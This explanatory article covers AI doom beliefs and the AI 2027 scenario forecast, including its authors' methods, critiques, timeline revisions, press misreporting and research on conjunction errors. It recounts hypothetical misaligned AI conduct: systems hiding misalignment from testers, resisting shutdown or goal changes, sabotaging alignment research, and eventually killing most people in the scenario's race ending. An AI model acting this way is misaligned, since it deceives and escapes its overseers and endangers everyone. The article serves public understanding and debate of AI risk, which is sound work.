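# How beliefs about AI doom spread, and the part played by influential forecasts

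## What AI doom beliefs and scenario forecasts are

AI doom belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who hold it are often called "doomers", a contested label, and some of them expect this outcome within years. The worry predates today's chatbots. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might far surpass human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014). In the 2020s much of the discussion has been about published forecasts. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a story about the next few years of AI development that ends, in one version, with human extinction. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of the 80,000 Hours Podcast,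 millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated, detailed story of one way the future could go that its authors offer as a guide to what is likely. Official scenarios usually have another purpose. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026, combines six critical uncertainties about AI into five contrasting futures so that policymakers can test a policy against each. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, described his own method in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of the coming year, treated it as having happened, and then did the same for each following year, always choosing the most plausible continuation he could think of. He still expected the real world to diverge quickly from the result.

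### Terms and the basic argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and a forecast can depend on which one is used. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) uses complex knowledge work as the test. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) instead forecasts "transformative AI", which the research group Epoch AI, in its guide to the report, explains as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's latest dates are for the full automation of AI research. These are different milestones, so a date given for one does not apply to the others.

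Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system has aims its makers or users did not intend. A person's timelines are their probabilities that AGI, or something like it, will arrive by each future date. "Short" timelines put its arrival within a few years. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

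The last term, p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or permanent loss of human control. Two such figures are comparable only when they refer to the same outcome, period and conditions, and often they don't. Kokotajlo, for example, told Rodriguez in July 2026 that AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions, but he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent if governments adopted the slowdown plan he favours. A person's p(doom) also can't be inferred from their timelines. In the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge summed up the outlook of the funder Open Philanthropy around 2020 as a median timeline of about thirty years and roughly a 10 percent chance of "utter AI ruin", but added that this summary leaves out a great deal of detail.

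*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the basic argument for doom in several steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI may end up pursuing something else, much as King Midas asked for gold and could no longer eat. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its goals unchanged will help the AI whatever its final goal is, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may also get better at making such improvements, and could quickly surpass human ability. When its makers discover the mistake and try to shut it down or change its goals, the AI has a reason to resist, even if it doesn't hate anyone. If it is superintelligent by then, it can anticipate what they will try, and they are unlikely to regain control.

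A reader can reject any of these steps. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Others accept that early systems will have flawed aims but expect engineers to find and fix the flaws as they go, as they do with most technologies. Kokotajlo answers that a sufficiently capable AI might recognise its own misalignment and hide it until it no longer needed to, in which case ordinary testing would miss the failures that matter most. Much of the technical dispute is about whether developers will get usable warnings before a mistake becomes irreversible.

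### Four claims in one

People discussing AI doom often treat four claims as one: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it would be catastrophic by default, and that catastrophe is nearly certain. "By default" means if developers and governments carry on roughly as they do now. Someone can believe the third claim but not the fourth if they expect developers and governments to change course.

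Priya, a hypothetical engineer, expects AGI before 2030. She thinks misalignment is a hard engineering problem of the kind that companies solve once failures start to cost them money, and her p(doom) is 3 percent. Martin, a hypothetical retired physicist, thinks present methods will stall and that AGI is fifty years off. But he also thinks a superintelligence built with today's understanding would probably kill everybody. He puts the chance that someone builds one this century at 40 percent, partly because he expects governments to forbid it, and the chance of catastrophe if someone does at 80 percent. His p(doom) for the century is the product of the two, 32 percent. Priya expects a far stranger decade than Martin does, but his p(doom) is about ten times hers. Asking them whether they "believe in AI doom" would reveal little about how their views differ.

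Real writers split along the same lines. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, held that AGI was near and that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people, but he called the control problem solvable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are almost certain that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, but they write that "the situation is not hopeless" because people can still choose not to build one. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment, or giving AI the intended aims, is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world is not on course to allow that much time.

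### Who takes part in the dispute

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, or to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well. They disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how bluntly to warn of it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that incrementalists keep a moderate tone to stay on good terms with academia, industry and government, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, bets that the public will respond better to a blunt case.

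Some people who build AI share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. That year Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, called for an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI before publishing the forecasts that made them famous.

Other critics put present harms first. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch want attention on misinformation, biased systems and lost privacy. Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment and found none. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the fear. That explanation is reasonable, although the paper does not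 come from a neutral party, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

Finally, some people expect AI to develop as electricity or the internet did. They think its effects will be large but will take decades, because firms have to reorganise and rules have to catch up. That would give the ordinary means of controlling a technology time to work. Someone in this group can accept that AGI is possible and reject the other three claims.

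*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between the AI safety community and critics of AI's present harms to their different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Both groups still distrust company promises and support many of the same regulations.

### The influential texts

- **September 2020.** Cotra circulated her draft report on "biological anchors", in which she estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution.
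- **August 2021.** Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI development, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.
- **June 2024.** Aschenbrenner extended recent trends in computing power and algorithms in *Situational Awareness* and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
- **April 2025.** Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, with one ending in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.
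- **September 2025.** Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for stopping altogether in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.
- **July 2026.** In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's group described how the US and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Cotra's report is a calculation, whereas the others are stories or manifestos. She made six guesses at the computation needed, ranging from the amount a human brain performs between birth and age 32 (about 10^28 operations, after adjustment) to the amount all animals with neurons performed over evolutionary history (about 10^41). She weighted each guess, then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets. She warned readers that the numbers were "very much in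 flux" and asked them not to share key charts without the reasoning. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide, the report had probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, but few people had probably read it in full.

### Why members of a group agree

Suppose that 80 of the 100 regulars on a forum expect AGI within ten years. They may have used the same new AI systems and each drawn the same conclusion from that shared evidence. Or there may be a selection effect, in which people who already expected AGI soon joined and stayed, while doubters never joined or later left. Or members may have influenced one another, moving towards the view because others on the forum held it. Influence can overlap with evidence, since a member who reads a friend's argument and checks the steps gains evidence through another person, but a member who accepts the conclusion because the friend is clever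 is only deferring to them.

A poll of the forum would find 80 out of 100 whether evidence, selection or influence produced the agreement, but each implies a different history. If it was evidence, members changed their minds after seeing new systems, and outsiders who saw the same systems should have changed theirs too. If it was selection, hardly any members changed their minds, and the doubters left or never joined. If it was influence, members changed their minds after a respected member spoke, and those who had not heard that member changed theirs less. To separate the three, a researcher needs to know what people believed when they joined, what those who left thought, and ideally what members would have answered before talking to each other. In practice the causes mix. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the AI risk community's timelines shorten in 2023, partly because of "various arguments percolating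 around" and partly because of the uncanny experience of talking to the new chatbots.

If eighty people agree after each examining the evidence, their agreement amounts to something like eighty checks, though not fully independent ones, but if they all followed one forecaster, it amounts to only one. The forecaster may still be right, and a good record is a fair reason to listen. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with him and found it "frighteningly accurate", although the flood of AI propaganda Kokotajlo had expected mostly did not appear.

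Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to separate the causes behind even a single number. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that her assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The real figure was about 10.7-fold. With the measured growth rates, a later version of the model puts AGI in 2030, a date that Alexander says "matches the current vibes". Evidence explains that revision, but Cotra had set the original rate of algorithmic progress partly by judgement, and wrote that there was "massive room" for it. We can't tell from the spreadsheet whether a sense of what would sound reasonable in 2020 pushed that judgement towards later dates.

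By late 2026, people who followed AI shared a good deal of evidence. Leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people used AI, compared with the hundreds of millions Kokotajlo had guessed in 2021. Such progress strongly supports the claim that AGI is near. It bears much less directly on whether AGI would be catastrophic by default, which depends on what aims the systems have and whether people can correct them. The second International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, still called AI's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

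## What AI 2027 claimed and how certain its authors were

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 with five named authors. Kokotajlo had the overall vision. He worked on the plot with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them livelier. The five predict on the front page that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They call the scenario their "best guess" at what that might look like, and say they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending anything.

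### How the team wrote it

Lifland described how AI 2027 was written in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He produced a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team worked forwards one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

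Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, security, AI goals, timelines and "takeoff", meaning the speed at which AI goes from automating software work to superintelligence. The team more or less forecast computing power first and then wrote the story to match. For AI goals, they listed several hypotheses about what an advanced system might want and put the one they found most likely into the plot. But they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those forecasts helped the team space some milestones, but Lifland told AXRP that they otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

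He also said that on the main points, such as when AI takes off and whether it is misaligned, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. Then they filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs a particular goal, and Lifland recalls giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He suspects that they made events too orderly. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome for every month will include no extraordinary events, even though the chance of at least one over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is about 63 percent.

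### The story up to the vote

The scenario opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but often make mistakes. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months and is building the world's largest data centres. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. By early 2026, AI has made software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone.

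In early 2027 the AIs come close to fully automating coding. China, which had been well behind, steals the leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and nearly catches up. The AIs then speed up the research that produces better AIs, and this loop takes them from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The US government, now aware of what AI could do in cyberwarfare, draws OpenBrain into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors.

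Meanwhile the systems' goals drift from what OpenBrain intended. At first they only misbehave occasionally, but later versions consistently have different goals. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research. The company continues until somebody quits and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders, knowing that China is only months behind, then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings.

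### Race and slowdown

In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. The misaligned AIs now do all the research, so they can pass their own aims on to their successors. Companies and governments hand them more and more decisions because they are so capable, and from 2028 robots build more robots in huge numbers. The US and China agree to end their rivalry by moving their AIs onto new chips that will run only a merged system meant to serve both countries, but it serves neither because both countries' AIs are misaligned. In 2030, once the AIs can keep themselves going without people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

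In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. Its staff don't have time to be sure that the new systems have the intended aims, but the systems do have them. A similar deal with China follows, in which only the Chinese AIs are misaligned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander expects that even successful alignment would by default leave power with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

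The team wrote the race ending first and thought it the more likely of the two. They wanted a hopeful alternative that started from roughly the same premises. For a while they tried to write one in which the world slows down long enough to be confident of success, but they couldn't make the politics believable. In the hopeful ending they published, the slowdown lasts a few months, and humanity is lucky that this is enough. Lifland said they also had two endings because a single one might have made the team look more certain than they were.

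The authors differed in how certain they were of catastrophe. Kokotajlo is among the gloomier forecasters. In a summary of her 2025 interview with him, Rodriguez reports that he gave humanity roughly 25–30 percent odds of reaching the future he hopes for, in which countries coordinate and verify each other's AI development. The remaining probability includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a world run by a few dozen magnates.

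### The most likely year and the median year

None of this establishes how confident the authors were in the year 2027. They chose it as their modal year, the single most likely one, but the most likely year can still have a low probability. The following forecast for the arrival of AGI is an invented example.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
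| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027, the single most likely year, but a forecaster with these numbers thinks it 84 percent likely that AGI will not arrive then. The cumulative chance is 49 percent at the end of 2029 and passes 50 percent early in 2030, so the median year is 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much sooner than next year but could take decades longer. Those later decades push the median later without making any one year in them more likely than 2027.

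The real forecasts had the same shape as the invented one. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the median years for AGI when the scenario came out as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Alexander told his readers much the same on launch day, in a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". They had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one in five chance that events go at least that quickly. 2027 can still be the most likely year at those odds, as it is in the invented forecast, where the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 24 percent.

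Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024, and the story kept that date after his median moved. Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038 at the time.

Calling the story a mode is open to a technical objection. The team worked by asking what would most plausibly happen next, and a chain of most likely steps does not necessarily lead to the most likely date. For example, a project might have three stages, each with a 50 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two and a 20 percent chance of taking three. If each stage takes its most likely time, the project finishes in three years, which has a probability of 12.5 percent. The most likely total is five years, at 28.5 percent, because there are many ways for at least one stage to overrun. If the team had found its date only by this method, 2027 would probably have been too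 early even for a mode. But they began with Kokotajlo's estimate and fitted the story to it, so the objection counts for less against the title than it might seem to.

### Titotal's critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines supplement, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers. One version of the supplement's model extends a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. These horizons had been doubling every few months.

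The supplement gives roughly 40 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third takes about 3.6, and an infinite number take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Titotal reported that someone had tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still peaked in 2026.

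The authors preferred another version of the model, which begins by estimating when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation did not use it; the forecasters entered their own dates instead. Titotal also found that a graph the team had been sharing, which compared new AI models with the predicted trend, did not come from the model at all. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, accepts both findings and recommends the critique, but disputes its broader conclusion that models this weak should not guide anyone's decisions. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, and the resulting dates for superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never.

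Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the discussion and paid titotal $500 from a fund for people who found errors. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and thought it plausible that RE-Bench did not belong in the model. They also agreed they should have said more clearly where judgement had overridden the fitted curve. But they stood by the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, with a probability of about 25 to 40 percent even in a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030. In a longer answer, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes and disagreed with most of the rest.

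Titotal was right on the most important point, that the supplement looked more like a measurement than it was. We can learn little about AI from a curve that reaches infinity from any starting point, however many simulations its makers run. This does less damage to the forecast itself, because Kokotajlo arrived at 2027 by his own judgement, more than a year before the model was finished. The forecast therefore rests on the opinion of people with good forecasting records, which is some evidence, though outsiders can't check it as they can an extrapolation. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

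The faulty graph made the authors' prediction look worse than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had mistakenly drawn.

### How the dates moved

The authors revised their forecasts several more times and changed which milestones they used. In their figures, AI counts as AGI only if it matches even the top experts. An "Automated Coder", an easier target, exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once the company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's January post and three later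 updates: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*; Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*; and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
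| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The August and November figures apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. A median also doesn't show how wide a forecast is. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving before January 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

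The April change came mostly from faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. In August the team tried two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates.

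They also compared their scenario with what actually happened. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario was taking about eighteen months. The best AI score on a standard programming test was 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the forecast of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90 percent. That is a respectable result for a scenario its authors had called faster than their median forecast, but it covers only the period before the intelligence explosion, and the rest of the scenario was much harder to predict.

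The November revision was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the scenario reaches five months later. As recently as February, the speed-up of research had been one of the measures on which actual progress lagged behind the scenario. The team now gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

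In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong about the next three months or METR's estimate is too high, and both possibilities are reasons for caution about the new dates. The authors could not confidently say what had gone wrong in the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

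In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), on 27 November, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and allowed that it might take until 2028 or 2029. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while the other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put it at about 20 percent.

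### The headlines about a delay

The later dates in the January 2026 forecast made the news. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Irish Examiner* carried the same story, which begins by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The *Washington Post* headline was "The world has a few more years". According to TechCentral.ie, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. *Inc.* reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, people survive until 2030.

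AI Futures Project objected that several articles implied the authors had been confident of 2027. It also objected that several compared the old modal year with the date the new model produces when every input has its median value, which was not a mode. Its third objection was that several attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the project's website, which at the time came from Lifland's more conservative inputs.

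Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast appear to have changed when it hasn't. If a reporter quoted the mode of the invented forecast above in one article and its median in the next, the forecaster would appear to have pushed AGI back by three years. Kokotajlo's median had moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the authors now expected AGI later, but they exaggerated the change and gave readers the impression that a firm prediction had failed.

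The authors accepted some of the blame, writing that the comparison was "tricky" because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team said it had contacted each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

### Whether the title and format misled readers

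AI 2027 explains in the first footnote on its front page, attached to the phrase "best guess", that its authors' median date for AGI is somewhat later than the story's and that the story shows "something like our mode". One of the team pointed this out in a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. In a section on the purpose of the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. On 22 November 2025, before the "delay" stories came out, they also added a dated note to the main text "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

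But these caveats were not much use to ordinary readers. Most people don't know how a mode differs from a median, and neither the footnote nor the later note gives the probability the authors put on 2027. The timelines supplement gave medians for the people who wrote it, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but apparently not for Kokotajlo, the lead author. Readers had to find Alexander's blog post or follow Kokotajlo on social media to learn that his median was 2028. Alexander's post also had the most helpful explanation of the scenario's date, in its sentence about an 80th percentile fast scenario. AI 2027 could have included this under its title in plain words, such as "we think there is about a one in five chance of things going this fast."

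The title, which consists of the subject and a year, gave readers the opposite impression, and so did the format. A month-by-month history has to start the intelligence explosion in a particular month and cannot show a range of dates running to 2070. Vivid detail may also make a story feel more likely than it is. The team had voted on names, and Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 scenario. He later wrote that, in hindsight, only one of his three favourites, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Some people in the same forum discussion defended the published title, saying nothing else would have attracted as much attention. They may be right, but a title that attracts readers can still mislead them about a forecast.

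Some journalists claimed that the authors were sure of 2027, although the page they were writing about showed otherwise. The authors are more to blame for readers confusing the mode with the median, since they put the mode in the title and the median in a footnote. Misunderstandings have persisted despite corrections, even among people who know the work well. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander when *AI 2027* came out, but when he introduced the November 2026 discussion, he said Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo began his answer by denying this. He thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the AI companies slowed down substantially.

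## Why a detailed story of the future can seem more probable than it is

Readers can come away from *AI 2027* thinking its events more likely than they are, even if they understand that 2027 was only the authors' single most likely year. People tend to judge an event's probability by how easily they can picture it, and a detailed story is easy to picture. The authors wanted some of this effect. Lifland told AXRP that they chose the format partly because readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

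### The conjunction rule

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Mathematicians call this the conjunction rule and write it P(A and B) ≤ P(A). It holds because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. This is true even if A causes B or the two usually go together. So each detail a story requires lowers its probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

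Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so at least one step will probably not happen. The more steps a story has, the more likely each one must be for the whole story to be probable.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
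| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Readers normally take the steps of a story one at a time, without multiplying their probabilities. They find each step reasonable and come away thinking the whole story is too.

### Experiments on imagined events

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced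 courses in probability and statistics made the same mistake. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. The feminist detail fits the fuller description, and people had judged that fit instead of the probability.

They then tested forecasts, questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension plus the invasion. The second figure should have been lower, because it excludes suspensions that happen without an invasion.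 Students made a similar error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, giving it a probability of 2.2 percent on its own and 3.1 percent when the question specified an earthquake in California as the cause.

Tversky and Kahneman think that a stated cause misleads people because it leads them to answer an easier question. Asked how likely it is that the Soviet Union will invade Poland and a diplomatic break will follow, people naturally consider how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, so it raises their estimate for the two events together. A stated motive has the same effect. In another problem, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 percent ranked "killed one of his employees" above his being a drug addict. The figure rose to 50 percent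 when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. *AI 2027* gives a cause or motive for nearly every event. For example, China steals the model's weights because it is behind, and the committee votes to carry on because the theft has left China only months behind.

People in the Linda problem may not be using "probable" in its mathematical sense, as some psychologists have objected, but that can't explain all the results. Tversky and Kahneman also offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also came up. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence.

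The result for the professional forecasters can be read another way. The two groups were separate, so no individual contradicted themselves. Some forecasters who were asked about Poland may not have thought of an invasion before, realised that it was a fairly plausible route to a diplomatic break, and sensibly raised their estimates. In that case the other group's estimates were too low because they had overlooked that route. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong but can't show which. Similarly, someone who has never pictured how people could lose control of AI may underestimate the chance of it, and a scenario might correct that.

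The effect was also small in absolute terms. A story more than tripled the forecasters' estimate but still left it below half of one percent. These results are not evidence that detail alone can make people nearly certain of an event they had thought very unlikely.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, without a new cause or argument. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Also asking people to explain the result made no further difference, which suggests that having a picture in mind mattered more than having reasons. A second experiment, with 93 students, had less clear results. Those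 who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Scenario consultants have their clients imagine a wide range of futures, an exercise intended to reduce overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' predictions for about twenty years, had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent. Better information can't explain that figure, since the true total is always 100. Scaling the average expert's total back to 100 would mean cutting each estimate by more than a third. Someone who reads a single scenario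 can't detect this error by adding up the probabilities.

The exercise also led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the same research, reports that the exercise worsened the scores of "foxes", Tetlock's term for flexible, tentative thinkers, because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit their theories, and their scores stayed the same.

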